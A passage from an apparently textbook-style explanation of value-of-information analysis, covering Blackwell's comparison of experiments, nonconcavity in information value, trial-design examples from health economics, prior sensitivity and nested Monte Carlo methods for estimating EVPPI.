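| Extended response test | 5% | £10,000 | 98% |

All four options are worth more than they cost, and the thermal response test has the largest net value, about £19,000. The extended test costs £5,000 more but removes little further uncertainty, so the extra precision is worth less than it costs.

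Langtry and colleagues caution that calculated values like these tend to be too low, because an analyst rarely lists every decision that a measurement could improve. For example, the meter might also reveal a failing pump, and the calculation would leave out that benefit.

### Ranking tests for every possible decision

Measurements can sometimes be ranked without going through the costs of each decision. A sample of 200 is worth at least as much as a sample of 100 of the same kind, because anyone can ignore the extra results. David Blackwell, an American statistician, found the general condition under which one experiment is at least as good as another for every decision maker, whatever their prior and costs.

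Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, compared two experiments by asking whether the results of one could be used to simulate the other. If a clerk reverses each result of the 90%/10% test with probability 3/8 before passing it on, the owner sees a positive result for 60% of weak parts (0.9 × 5/8 + 0.1 × 3/8) and 40% of sound ones, exactly as with the 60%/40% test. Adding noise to the better test therefore reproduces the poorer one, so the better test can't be worth less to anyone.

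The mathematicians Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman had proposed another comparison, based on what a decision maker can achieve with each experiment. *Notes on Blackwell Dominance* describes it using lists of expected losses, one for each true state, that a decision maker can achieve by applying different decision rules to an experiment's results. One experiment is better than another if, for every list the other can achieve, it can achieve one with no higher loss in any state. Sherman and Stein proved that the two comparisons agree when the experiments have finitely many outcomes. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a new proof and removed that restriction. The surprising half of the theorem is that if every decision maker values one experiment at least as highly as another, then adding noise to the first can reproduce the second.

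Blackwell showed that, for two states, the comparison depends only on the two kinds of error, which for the machine part are missed weak parts and false alarms. The 90%/10% test and the test without false alarms show why the comparison often cannot rank two tests. An owner who tolerates no false alarms can only ignore the 90%/10% test, but can detect 60 per cent of weak parts with the other. An owner who accepts false alarms on 10 per cent of sound parts can detect 90 per cent of weak parts with the 90%/10% test, but at most 64 per cent with the other, by repairing after every positive result and a random tenth of the negative ones.

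Which test is worth more depends on the repair cost. The 90%/10% test is worth more at a repair cost of 20, but above 25 the test without false alarms is worth more. At 40, a false alarm wastes twice as much as at 20, and the 90%/10% test is worth 1.8, against 3.6 for the test without false alarms.

One experiment ranks above another only if it does at least as well at every possible trade-off between errors, which is seldom true of experiments of different kinds. Adding patients to a trial always moves it up the ranking, but following fewer patients for longer does not necessarily do so. Comparing those two designs therefore requires knowing the decision and its costs.

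### Why the value can stay at zero and then rise

Even for a single kind of test, the value need not grow smoothly with the amount of data. The 60%/40% test had value only when the owner could take three, because the owner repairs only when positive results outnumber negative ones by at least three. A fourth test adds nothing, because it can turn a lead of three into two or four, and a lead of one into zero or two, and none of these gives the owner a reason to change the choice made after three tests. A fifth test raises the value to 1.13. The last column of the table assumes a price of 0.20 per test.

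| Number of 60%/40% tests | Value | Net value at 0.20 each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.20 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.40 |
| 3 | 0.58 | −0.02 |
| 4 | 0.58 | −0.22 |
| 5 | 1.13 | 0.13 |
| 7 | 1.63 | 0.23 |
| 9 | 2.07 | 0.27 |
| 11 | 2.47 | 0.27 |
| 13 | 2.84 | 0.24 |

Any package of one to four tests loses money, and the best package has eleven. An owner who buys the next test only if that test alone is worth its price would never buy the first one.

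The owner can do better by buying the tests one at a time, stopping at the first negative result and repairing after three positives. The value is still 0.58, because both plans lead to a repair only after three positives. But the owner buys the second test only 42 per cent of the time and the third only 18 per cent, so the plan uses 1.6 tests on average and its net value is about 0.26 instead of −0.02. After two positives, the third test is worth 3.2, although the same test was worth nothing at the start.

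Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz gave a general account in "A Nonconcavity in the Value of Information" (1984), showing that under their conditions the first small amount of information has no marginal value. Ramsey's curve shows why. A weak signal moves the probability slightly up or down, and these movements average to zero, so a curve that is nearly straight over that short distance gives almost no gain. Doubling the signal's strength doubles the movement and roughly quadruples the gain. *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information* explains that free information is never harmful, so if the first small amount adds nothing, useful information must bring increasing returns at some later point.

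The owner's case is more extreme because there are only two actions. If a test is right with the same probability q for weak and for sound parts, it is worth nothing until q reaches about 0.69, and 26q − 18 after that, rising to 8 for a perfect test. *More Nonconcavities in Information Processing Functions* finds this pattern in general. The value has a kink wherever the best action after some signal changes, and it is linear between kinks when the probabilities of the signals change linearly.

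Chade and Schlee point out in *Another look at the Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* (2002) that Radner and Stiglitz's original proof needs finitely many states and signals, which excludes most studies of how much information to buy. It also excludes the manufacturer's trial batches, whose errors are normally distributed. With an expected gain of $1,000, the second batch was worth slightly more than the first. If the expected gain is exactly zero, so that the manufacturer has no preference either way, the first batch is worth $357 and the second only $104, so returns diminish from the start. De Lara and Gilotte's *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* (2007) gives a condition on the information source alone under which the first small amount of information has zero marginal value, whatever the decision maker's preferences.

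The result also depends on how the amount of information is measured. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, shows that one natural measure makes the value concave throughout, so that returns never increase, while another measure almost never does. In the machine part example, suppose a laboratory offers a perfect test but loses some of the samples. The value of the service is 8 times the share of samples it returns, so it is worth something at any share above zero. For someone buying data, the useful measure is the unit the seller charges by, and the safest course is to calculate the net value at many study sizes, including large ones, before concluding that a study is not worth its cost.

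### From one person to everyone affected

A test on one machine part informs one owner, but the result of a clinical trial informs the treatment of every later patient. The service pays for the trial once and gains from it each time it treats someone. Jackson and colleagues therefore multiply the value per person by the number of people, present and future, whom the decision will affect. They warn that this number is itself uncertain and that analysts should vary it. Economists also discount later years, so that

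population value = value per person × Σ N / (1 + r)^t

where N is the number of people affected each year, r the yearly discount rate, and t runs over the years in which the decision applies. The last of those years is the time horizon. It ends when a newer treatment is likely to replace the one under study.

*Assessing the value for money, from a policy maker perspective* (Breeze, Pidd and colleagues, 2025) works through a full example using SWiM, a web-based course with a guide, meant to stop people regaining weight after they finish a weight-loss programme. SWiM costs about £221 a person. A small study had found a difference of 3.86 kg in its favour after six months, with a 95 per cent interval from 7.83 kg in its favour to 0.11 kg against it. Nobody knew how long the effect would last, so in a four-hour workshop four experts estimated the likely difference after one and two years. A simulation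 of 50,000 individuals then turned the weight differences into lifetime costs and health, with each year of life in full health valued at £20,000.

Breeze and colleagues compared 24 possible trials, which combined six groups of participants, one or two years of follow-up, and 500 or 2,000 people. They estimated the value of each by regression on 3,000 simulated trial results. The trials would cost between £1.54 million and £2.57 million. Overheads are large, and extra participants add little to the cost. The table shows the largest and longest trial for each group, each costing £2.57 million. The values are calculated over a ten-year horizon with a discount rate of 3.5 per cent.

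| People who have just finished | Number a year | Value per person | Value over ten years | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural weight management | 18,323 | £20.58 | £3.25 million | £0.68 million |
| Specialist weight management | 5,446 | £16.12 | £0.76 million | −£1.81 million |
| Diabetes prevention programme | 53,000 | £29.39 | £13.41 million | £10.84 million |
| Digital weight management | 14,268 | £14.16 | £1.74 million | −£0.83 million |
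| Diabetes remission programme | 960 | £20.15 | £0.17 million | −£2.40 million |
| Any of these programmes | 89,742 | £20.47 | £15.81 million | £13.24 million |

Twelve of the 24 designs are worth more than they cost. These are all four designs for each of three groups: behavioural weight management, diabetes prevention, and all programmes together. The number of people who would benefit matters more than the value per person. A trial among people who have finished the remission programme is worth about as much per person as one across all programmes, but fewer than a thousand people a year would benefit. The value per person is highest for diabetes prevention, where SWiM has the smallest expected benefit and only a 65 per cent chance of being cost-effective. The decision is closest there, so new evidence is most likely to change it.

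The rule uses net value because enlarging a trial can add more cost than value. For behavioural weight management with two years of follow-up, going from 500 to 2,000 participants adds £557,000 of value and £570,000 of cost, so the smaller trial is slightly better. For all programmes together, the same increase adds £2.4 million of value for the same cost. Whether longer follow-up is worth more than extra participants may also depend on the programme. A two-year trial of 500 is worth more per person than a one-year trial of 2,000 for behavioural weight management (£17.06 against £15.49) but slightly less for the remission programme (£15.96 against £16.29), though a gap that small could be simulation error.

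The calculation ignores delay. Its multiplier, 8.61, is the discounted sum of ten full years starting immediately, as if the trial's results were available on the first day. People who finish their programmes while the trial is running get no benefit from it. If recruitment and analysis add a year, a one-year trial produces results after two years and a two-year trial after three. The best design then keeps a net value of about £7.9 million, but all four trials for behavioural weight management fall below zero, and the number of designs with a positive net value drops from twelve to eight. Breeze and colleagues calculate that about 15,000 people a year would have to use SWiM to justify the trial. With the same assumptions about delay, the threshold would be nearer 22,000.

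### Adopting a treatment and continuing to study it

Karl Claxton, a health economist at the University of York, argued in "The Irrelevance of Inference" (1999) that a health service should decide separately which treatment to use now and whether to pay for more evidence. In his view, it should use the treatment with the highest expected net benefit, however uncertain the difference, and buy more evidence when the net value of that evidence is positive. Significance tests have no part in either decision. A test measures how surprising the data would be if the treatments were equally good, and the usual 5 per cent threshold is the same whether a mistake would cost a thousand pounds or a billion. If the service waits for significance before switching treatments, patients continue to receive the one it expects to be worse.

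The two approaches lead to different decisions about SWiM. For all programmes together, the expected net benefit is £295 a person, but the 95 per cent interval runs from −£173 to £1,162 and the probability that SWiM is good value is 0.75. The evidence is insufficient by the usual standard, but on Claxton's argument the health service should offer the programme now. Withholding it from about 90,000 people a year gives up roughly £26 million a year in expected net benefit, more than the trial is worth over the full ten years.

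Adopting a treatment can be hard to undo. Stephen Palmer and Peter Smith (2000) pointed out that when a service can't recover its investment in training or equipment, keeping the option to wait has a value that a comparison of expected net benefits leaves out. Adoption can also end research, because few patients will agree to a trial that might deny them a treatment they can already get, and a manufacturer whose product is on sale has little reason to pay for one. Simon Eckermann and Andrew Willan (2007) therefore compared adopting at once, adopting while a trial runs, and delaying adoption until a trial is complete, and included the cost of reversing the decision.

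These effects can be counted in the calculation without a significance test. Claxton and colleagues did this in a 2012 report for NICE, which advises the English health service on which treatments to fund. They set out when a treatment should be available only to patients in a study, taking account of costs that cannot be recovered and of research that approval would prevent. The SWiM figures favour immediate adoption even if it made a trial impossible, because waiting three years would give up about £77 million, and a trial that reported then would be worth about £10 million. A web-based course with non-specialist guides should also be cheap to withdraw. The conclusion might be different for a surgical technique that needs new operating theatres.

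Another objection is that significance tests protect the service from manufacturers, who have an interest in presenting a lucky small trial as a real effect. Expected net benefit does not protect the service if the analyst takes the trial at face value. The remedy consistent with Claxton's argument is a prior that discounts such evidence. This is more precise than a fixed threshold, but the size of the discount is open to dispute.

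Some people would also reject the risk neutrality behind the argument. The usual answer is Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind's (1970) argument that a government can ignore the risks of its investments because it spreads them so widely. Their argument works well for the money but less well for the health effects, because a patient who receives the worse treatment bears the whole loss.

### Studies with missing data or without randomisation

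Most calculations of EVSI assume a perfect randomised trial. Benetti, Baio and Heath (2026), in *Calculating the Expected Value of Sample Information accounting for missing data*, consider trials in which some participants drop out before their outcomes are measured. They simulate a complete trial for each of 5,000 sets of inputs, then delete about half the outcomes, with those of older and sicker participants more likely to be deleted. They fill the gaps by multiple imputation, which predicts each missing outcome several times from the participant's known characteristics, and estimate the EVSI by regression on the results.

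When half the outcomes are missing and have to be imputed, the EVSI falls by 13 per cent on average in a simple model with 100 participants, and by 10 per cent in a model of chemotherapy side effects with 1,000 participants. Discarding the incomplete records instead lowers it by 23 and 13 per cent respectively. The EVSI falls most, by 29 and 19 per cent, when the chance of dropping out also depends on the outcome, because imputation from known characteristics is then biased.

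To recover the full value of a complete trial, Benetti and colleagues would recruit 210 people instead of 100 in one trial, and 2,450 instead of 1,000 in the chemotherapy trial. The standard adjustment divides the planned number by the share who stay, which gives 200 and 2,000, so it falls 450 people short for the chemotherapy trial. But the value of the complete trial is not the right target for a funder, because recruiting 1,450 more people to recover a tenth of the value is worthwhile only if the extra value, summed over all future patients, exceeds the cost of recruiting them.

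Benetti, Baio and Heath (2026), in *Expected Value of Sample Information for Observational Studies*, do the same for studies that record what happens to patients whose doctors choose their treatment. The treated and untreated groups then differ in ways that affect the outcome (confounding). Benetti and colleagues again start from a simulated randomised trial, but remove mostly older people from the treated group and mostly younger people from the untreated group. They then weight the remaining participants so that the groups match. The weighted estimate relies heavily on the few remaining older treated and younger untreated people, so it becomes less precise, and the data less valuable, as the imbalance grows.

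Here 180 observed patients match 100 randomised ones in the simple model, and 2,250 match 1,000 in the chemotherapy model. The usual correction for unequal weights gives 1,792 instead of 2,250. Records of routine care are often much cheaper than a trial, so 2,250 of them may still have a larger net value than a trial of 1,000 patients. These numbers hold only when the study measures every characteristic that influences both treatment and outcome. In the simulations, age is the only such characteristic, and the analyst knows it. If doctors also chose treatments based on an unrecorded characteristic that affects the outcome, the estimate would be biased, and a larger sample would not remove the bias.

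### How much the answer depends on the prior

Every value in this section depends on what the decision maker believed before collecting data. For the machine part, the 90%/10% test is worth 5.4 if the probability of a weak part is 0.10. At 0.05 it is worth only 1.7, so the owner should not buy it even at a price of 3. Its value peaks at 12.8 when the probability is 0.20, where repairing the part and leaving it alone cost the same. At a price of 6, an owner should buy the test if they put the probability at 0.11 but not if they put it at 0.10, and few owners could justify choosing one of these estimates over the other.

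Langtry and colleagues note that a seemingly harmless change to a probability distribution can make one action best in every case, which reduces the value of information to zero. Breeze and colleagues acknowledge that the distribution for the programme's effect in the SWiM analysis comes from four experts, fewer than guidance suggests.

Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, measures how much this matters when the evidence supports several priors. The decision is between standard care and a drug that reduces the side effects of chemotherapy. Under one reference prior, a trial is worth about £97 per future patient with 20 patients in each arm, £243 with 150 and £320 with 2,000. Perfect information would be worth £329. Iskandar then combines three readings of the evidence on the drug's effect with two sources for the underlying risk of hospital admission and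 two for the risk of dying in hospital, which gives 12 priors. Across them, the value of the largest trial ranges from about £78 to £339.

Choosing among defensible priors can therefore matter more than increasing the trial a hundredfold. If the results would guide the treatment of 10,000 people, the largest trial is worth between £0.8 million and £3.4 million, depending on the prior. At a cost of £2 million, it is worth running under only some of the priors. The better treatment also depends on the prior. It is the drug under priors that use only the trial evidence, and standard care under those that discount that evidence.

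Averaging priors can give a higher EVPI than any of them has alone. The EVPI under the 12 priors runs from £84 to £349, but Iskandar finds that a weighted mixture of two of them, one favouring the drug and the other standard care, has an EVPI of £514. At that mixture the two treatments have the same expected net benefit, so the health service is likely to regret choosing either one. Averaging conflicting evidence adds uncertainty about which treatment is better, which makes information to settle the question more valuable.

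Iskandar suggests reporting the whole range and comparing it with the price. Perfect information is worth buying under every admissible prior at £50 per patient and under none at £800. At £250 the answer depends on the prior, which a single calculation with the reference value of £329 would not show.

### When free information is unwelcome

Good's theorem rules out a negative value for free information only when the decision maker maximises expected utility with definite probabilities and has the same options after the observation. If any of these conditions fails, the decision maker can have reason to refuse free information.

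Peter Wakker (1988) showed that people whose preferences violate expected utility can prefer to make a decision without more information. In a well-known pattern that Maurice Allais described in 1953, many people prefer a certain $1 million to a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million, but prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. Suppose such a person has an 11 per cent chance of winning a first draw, and a winner receives either the certain $1 million or the 10 in 11 chance of $5 million. If they must choose before the draw, they take the gamble, which gives them a 10 per cent chance of $5 million overall. If they choose after learning that they have won, they take the certain $1 million. Before the draw, that amounts to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million, which they consider worse, so they would rather choose without knowing the result.

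Other people's reactions can also make information harmful. Jack Hirshleifer (1971) pointed out that public information can destroy insurance. Suppose no one can repair the machine parts, and a large group of owners plan to insure one another by paying 10 each. Before anyone signs a policy, a laboratory publishes a perfect test of every part. The owners of sound parts then have no reason to join, and the owners of weak ones face the full loss of 100. The average cost is still 10, but before the results are known, each owner faces a one in ten chance of losing 100 instead of a certain payment of 10. Owners who dislike risk would all have voted against the test. Good's proof does not apply because the price of insurance changes once the result is public.

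Something similar can happen to someone who has a range of probabilities and judges each action by its worst expected result over that range. Consider a bet that wins 12 if a fair coin lands heads and loses 10 otherwise. Its expected gain is 1, so this person accepts it. Suppose they can first learn, for free, whether heads and some other event either both happened or both failed to happen, and that they know nothing about the other event's probability. Whatever the answer, the probability of heads could now be anything from 0 to 1, because it depends entirely on that unknown probability. Their worst case is now a certain loss of 10, so they refuse the bet after either answer and forgo the expected gain of 1. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman (1993) studied this widening of probabilities, called dilation, and Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele (2016) showed that a decision maker of this kind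 can rationally pay to avoid free evidence.

The loss disappears if the person can decide beforehand to take the bet whatever they learn. Iskandar proves that under the worst-case rule, information never has a negative value if the available plans include those that ignore it. Iskandar also gives an example in which removing those plans lowers the value from 0 to −0.5. A health service that commissions a trial usually has this freedom, since it can decide in advance what to do with each result and can carry on as before if the findings are inconclusive.

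## Nested simulation and why it needs so many model runs, 1994–2010

An analyst who has estimated the expected costs with a computer model can estimate the EVPI from the same runs. Suppose they draw 1,000 sets of inputs from the prior and run the model for both actions on each set. The results form a table with 1,000 rows and two columns of costs. The lower column average estimates the minimum expected cost with current information. Someone with perfect information would pick the cheaper action in every row, so the average of the row minima estimates the expected cost with perfect information. The estimated EVPI is the lower column average minus the average row minimum.

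For the fatigue crack, the expected cost of doing nothing is 9,217, estimated from a million simulated sets of inputs. Doing nothing is cheaper in the sets without a failure, where it costs 0, and maintenance is cheaper in the 0.92 per cent with a failure, where it costs 10,000. Choosing the cheaper action in each set costs 92 on average, so the EVPI is 9,217 − 92 = 9,125. Calculating it needs no further runs.

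Few measurements reveal every input. An inspector can measure a crack today but not the stresses it will meet later. The EVPPI is the value of learning some inputs exactly while the rest stay uncertain. If x₁ stands for the inputs to learn, then

EVPPI = min over a of E[c(a, x)] − E[min over a of E[c(a, x) | x₁]]

This is the EVSI formula with the exact value of x₁ in place of the measurement y.

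Suppose the machine part is weak if its metal is poor and its weld is faulty, and sound otherwise. The two faults are independent, with probabilities 0.2 and 0.5, so the probability of a weak part is still 0.1. If the owner learns that the metal is poor, the part is weak with probability 0.5, and the owner repairs it for 20 rather than face an expected failure cost of 50. If the metal is good, the part needs no repair. Learning about the metal therefore cuts the expected cost from 10 to 0.2 × 20 = 4 and is worth 6. Learning that the weld is faulty raises the probability of a weak part only to 0.2, where repairing and not repairing have the same expected cost, so learning about the weld alone is worth nothing. Learning about both is worth the full EVPI of 8, because an owner who knows that the metal is poor can then repair the part only if the weld is also faulty.

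The values of learning different inputs can also overlap. In *Calculating partial expected value of perfect information via Monte Carlo sampling algorithms* (2007), Brennan, Kharroubi and colleagues modelled two drugs and found that learning how much each one improves quality of life was worth 46 and 24 per cent of the EVPI separately, but 57 per cent together, less than the sum of 70 per cent. Valuing together the inputs that a single study would measure is therefore safer than adding up their separate values.

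### Which inputs matter to the decision

"Sensitivity Analysis and the Expected Value of Perfect Information" (Felli and Hazen, 1998) proposed the EVPPI as a measure of an input's importance. A common alternative is the Sobol' index, the share of the variance in the model's output that would disappear, on average, if the analyst knew the input. For the cost of leaving the machine part alone, the index is 0.44 for the metal and 0.11 for the weld, even though the weld's EVPPI is zero.

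*Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (Straub, Betz and colleagues, 2025) compares the two measures for a flood basin on the Danube in Bavaria. The basin would cost €41.8 million and prevent an expected €48.5 million of flood damage, so building it is the better choice. The table shows three of the model's 14 uncertain inputs.

| Uncertain input | EVPPI | Sobol' index |
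|---|---|---|
| Indirect damage, as a share of direct damage | €215,000 | 0.34 |
| Height of the dike crests | €200 | 0.05 |
| Outflow coefficient for a dike breach | €0 | 0.01 |

The EVPPI also gives an upper limit on what a study of indirect damage alone could be worth to this decision, here €215,000. The Sobol' index gives no such limit. These figures come from only 200 model evaluations and a straight-line fit for each input, and the model was still under revision, so the €200 is only a rough indication that the value is close to zero.

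The calculation discounts future damage at 2 per cent a year. At 1 per cent, the basin's expected advantage rises to €27.7 million, and every EVPPI falls to almost zero because no plausible value of any one input would reverse the decision. The Sobol' indices stay the same. The EVPPIs are highest at a rate of about 2.5 per cent, where the basin just breaks even.

The same paper has a more extreme case, the choice among three Swiss sites for a nuclear waste repository. The model computes the probability that erosion will expose the waste within a million years. The rate at which the rock rises strongly affects that probability and has a large Sobol' index at all three sites, but Nördlich Lägern has the lowest probability whatever the rate. Learning the rate is therefore worth nothing for this choice. The analysis covers only erosion, one of 13 criteria in the real selection.

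The two measures agree for one kind of decision. Suppose the decision maker must choose a number, such as the capacity of a pump, and the loss is the squared difference between that number and the model's output. The best choice is the mean of the output, and its expected loss is the output's variance. After learning an input, the best choice is the new mean, and the expected loss is the variance that remains. The EVPPI is therefore the expected reduction in variance. The EVPI is the whole variance, so the EVPPI divided by the EVPI is the Sobol' index.

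The EVPI can overstate what research is worth when it includes the value of knowing things nobody can learn. Another example from Straub and colleagues is a choice among three systems that protect against an uncertain load. Perfect information is worth €2.3 million, but much of that comes from knowing the highest future load. Learning everything that research could reveal is worth only €0.92 million. To calculate the smaller figure, the analyst must average over future loads before choosing a system, then average again over what research might reveal. For the Danube basin, each of the 200 evaluations is already an average over 3,600 simulated floods.

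### Two loops

The EVPPI needs this double averaging because the choice of action comes between the two averages. If the analyst takes the minimum in every row of the table, the result is the value of learning everything. If the analyst takes it only after averaging all the rows, the result is the value of learning nothing. For the EVPPI, the analyst has to average over the inputs that stay unknown, choose the action, and then average over the inputs to be learned. The general method, nested simulation, does this with one loop inside another:

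1. Draw a value of the inputs to be learned from their prior distribution.
2. Draw many sets of the remaining inputs from their distribution given that value.
3. Run the model for every set and every action, and average the cost of each action.
4. Record the lowest of these averages.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 many times and average the recorded figures.
6. Subtract the result from the minimum expected cost now, which comes from a single large set of runs.

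With 1,000 outer draws, 1,000 inner draws for each and two actions, the loops take two million model runs, or about 23 days on one computer at one second a run. This gives the EVPPI of one input or one group of inputs, so valuing ten inputs separately takes ten times as long. If the analyst also records the average physical outcome for each outer draw, such as the probability of failure, the EVPPI can be recalculated for different prices, such as a new cost of failure, without new runs.

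Step 2 is simple when the inputs are independent, because the remaining inputs keep their prior distribution. When the inputs are correlated, learning one changes the distribution of the others. Strong and Oakley point out in *An Efficient Method for Computing Single-Parameter Partial Expected Value of Perfect Information* that nested simulation is difficult to use if this conditional distribution is hard to sample.

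To estimate the EVSI, the outer loop draws a set of inputs and simulates the measurement result they would produce, and the inner loop must always draw from the posterior given that result. In the crack problem, many combinations of initial size, stress and material could produce the same reading after 100,000 cycles. The analyst needs further runs of the crack model to find them, before calculating the cost of any action.

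### Why a short inner loop overstates the value

Making fewer inner draws reduces the number of model runs but biases the estimated value of information upward. For each outer draw, the analyst compares the actions' averages, which contain simulation error, and records the lowest. An action whose average is too low by chance is more likely to have the lowest one. The recorded minimum is therefore too low on average, which raises the estimate. In health economics, the analyst instead records the highest average net benefit, which is too high on average for the same reason.

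Suppose that two actions have the same expected cost for some outer draw. If the difference between their costs has a standard deviation of 10 and the analyst makes 100 inner draws, the estimated difference has a standard error of 10/√100 = 1. The expected error in the estimated minimum cost is this standard error times the unit normal loss function at zero, which gives 0.4. If the expected costs differ by 2 instead, the loss function at two standard errors gives an expected error of 0.008, because noise seldom reverses the order of the two actions.

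In the weld example, this bias can make worthless information appear valuable. For a part with a faulty weld, the two actions have the same expected cost, and the cost of doing nothing is either 0 or 100, with a standard deviation of 40. With 100 inner draws, the estimated minimum expected cost is on average about 1.6 too low. Half of all parts have a faulty weld, and the others never fail, so the estimated EVPPI averages 0.8 when the true value is zero. More outer draws reduce the noise in the estimate, but its average stays at 0.8.

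*Simulation Sample Sizes for Monte Carlo Partial EVPI Calculations* (Oakley, Brennan and colleagues, 2010) proves that this bias is upward or zero and depends on the number of inner draws but not outer draws. The estimate of the minimum expected cost under current information has a similar error, which lowers the estimated EVPPI. In a simple example, Brennan and colleagues found that when they estimated this minimum from only 1,000 draws, the EVPPI estimate was too low overall for any inner loop of more than 100 draws. Estimating the minimum needs only one loop, so extra draws for it add comparatively little computation.

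### How many draws to make

Brennan and colleagues varied the number of draws in both loops of their two-drug model when estimating the value of learning the share of patients who respond to each drug. With ten draws in each loop, the estimated EVPPI was 44 per cent of the EVPI. With 1,000 outer and 10,000 inner draws, it settled at 25 per cent. They found that 100 outer and 500 inner draws usually gave the right order of magnitude, and concluded that most of the computing effort should go to the inner loop.

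In their measurements, however, adding outer draws reduced random error more than adding inner draws did. Tripling the outer draws cut the standard deviation of the estimate to 0.62 of its former size, while using five times as many inner draws cut it only to 0.89. The reason to add inner draws is to reduce bias, and the number needed depends on how often the actions nearly tie.

Oakley and colleagues offer a way to estimate how many draws the full calculation needs before running it. The analyst makes 21 outer draws with 30 inner draws each, 630 model runs in all, and estimates the mean and spread of each action's net benefit at every outer draw. The analyst then simulates averages from normal distributions with those means and spreads to estimate the bias for any number of inner draws, without running the model again. The variation among the 21 outer draws shows how many outer draws the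 full calculation needs.

They tested this on two models of a choice between two drugs. One is a simple decision tree, in which the true EVPPI of a response rate is 15 per cent of the EVPI. The other follows patients through 20 periods, and the EVPPI of the probabilities of moving between health states is 82 per cent of the EVPI. The table compares their predictions for three ways of dividing 50,000 draws, as percentages of the EVPI.

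| Outer × inner draws | Decision tree: bias | Decision tree: 95% interval | 20-period model: bias | 20-period model: 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 500 | 0.25 | ±8.1 | 0.00 | ±29.8 |
| 500 × 100 | 1.58 | ±3.9 | 0.27 | ±13.4 |
| 5,000 × 10 | 15.61 | ±2.0 | 2.62 | ±4.4 |

The division that Brennan and colleagues suggest is a poor choice for both models. For the 20-period model, ten inner draws are enough and the outer draws matter most, but the same division would double the estimate for the decision tree. The actual spread for the 20-period model was somewhat wider than predicted, but not enough to change the comparison. *Multilevel and Quasi Monte Carlo Methods* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) applies multilevel methods to the EVPPI, which avoids choosing a single length for the inner loop.

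As general guidance, Oakley and colleagues suggest 500 draws in each loop for estimating an order of magnitude. In the decision tree, going from 500 to 1,000 draws in each loop takes four times as long and narrows the interval only from ±3.6 to ±2.5.

Oakley and colleagues' third model, which the British authorities used to assess drugs for multiple sclerosis, took seven seconds a run and had 128 uncertain inputs. With 10,000 draws in each loop, estimating the EVPPI of one input would have taken 22 years. The pilot runs suggested that an accurate estimate needed at least a million runs, or 81 days. Even with 1,000 draws in each loop, the predicted 95 per cent interval for the EVPPI of one cost input was about £3,700 wide, compared with an EVPI of £8,855 a patient. The researchers used a Gaussian process instead of nested simulation for this model.

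### Ways round the inner loop

Some ways of reducing the number of runs keep both loops. For a single input, Brennan and colleagues note that ten or fewer well-chosen values, suitably weighted, can replace about 1,000 random outer draws. That would reduce the two million runs to 20,000, which would take under six hours at one second each. Removing the inner loop eliminates more runs but requires assumptions about the model.

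Chávez and Henrion (1994), in *Efficient Estimation of the Value of Information in Monte Carlo Models*, assume that each action's payoff is linear in the inputs. They run the model on one random sample of inputs and fit a linear regression to the payoff of each of the two best actions. For each input, they multiply the difference between the two slopes by the input's standard deviation to get s, the standard deviation of the posterior mean advantage of the better action. They then calculate the EVPPI from s and the average advantage with the formula that Raiffa and Schlaifer used for the trial batches. The same set of runs gives the EVPPI of every input.

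For imperfect information, Chávez and Henrion ask for the ratio r of the prior variance to the posterior variance and multiply s² by (r − 1)/r. The manufacturer's four trial batches halve the variance, so r is 2 and s² falls from 4 to 2, as before.

The method is exact if there are two actions, the payoffs are linear, and the inputs are independent and normal. The machine part's inputs are not normal, because its metal and weld are each either good or bad. As a result, the formula gives 4.0 instead of 6 for the value of learning about the metal, and 0.8 instead of 0 for the value of learning about the weld.

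Chávez and Henrion applied the method to a military model for evacuating American civilians from a country in crisis. Planners choose among 27 combinations of security forces, safe havens and transport, and nine of the model's inputs are uncertain. Learning how many Americans were in the capital was worth about six lives, and learning how fast they could reach the assembly points there was worth more than seven. Computing all nine values took under two minutes on a desktop computer of the time. Chávez and Henrion tested only speed and left the comparison with exact answers to later work. The method compares only two of the 27 plans, so it misses any value that comes from switching to one of the other 25.

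Felli and Hazen suggested a different shortcut, fixing the inputs that stay unknown at their means. Each outer draw then needs one run per action, so with two actions, 1,000 outer draws take 2,000 runs, or 33 minutes at one second each. The shortcut is exact if all the inputs are independent and the payoff is a sum of products of them, such as the probability of admission times days in hospital times cost per day. Brennan and colleagues add that it is also exact if the payoff is linear in the inputs that stay unknown and those inputs are independent of the inputs to be learned, even if they are correlated with one another.

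Outside these conditions the shortcut can fail badly. When Brennan and colleagues introduced correlations of 0.6 between inputs of the two-drug model, the shortcut's EVPPI for the response rates, as a percentage of the EVPI, was 36 points below the nested estimate. When they made the model follow patients through ten or more periods, the shortcut gave negative values, which are impossible for an EVPPI. In a non-linear model, the net benefit at the mean inputs can be lower than the mean net benefit, and the shortcut counts that gap as a loss from information. Some British studies of the late 1990s were based on a misunderstanding of the method and reported the expected loss that would remain after learning the inputs, which for the machine part's metal would be 2 instead of 6.

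*Strategies for Efficient Computation of the Expected Value of Partial Perfect Information* (Madan, Ades and colleagues, 2014) describes five shortcuts and the condition each one requires. In the table, "learned" inputs are those whose value the analyst wants to estimate, and "other" inputs stay uncertain.

| Substitute for the inner loop | Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Means of the other inputs | Payoff linear in the other inputs, which are independent of the learned ones | Exact |
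| Means of the other inputs | Payoff contains products of other inputs, all independent of one another and of the learned ones | Exact |
| Averages of whole expressions in the other inputs | Each term is a function of learned inputs times a function of other inputs, and the two groups are independent | Exact, given accurate averages |
| Taylor series, which corrects the value at the mean for curvature | A smooth curve combines learned inputs with one independent other input | Approximate |
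| Spline, a flexible curve fitted to simulated results | A smooth curve combines one learned input with other inputs correlated with it | Approximate |

They applied these to fluid treatments for African children with severe malaria. If a health service pays $250 for a year of life in full health, perfect information is worth $561 a child. Learning how the fluids affect deaths and neurological damage, which takes a randomised trial, is worth $342. Learning how often early neurological damage persists, which a six-month follow-up study could measure, is worth $239. The shortcuts took 9 to 84 seconds per value, against about half an hour for nested simulation. For one input, nested simulation with 1,000 inner draws also overstated the value by about 3 per cent.

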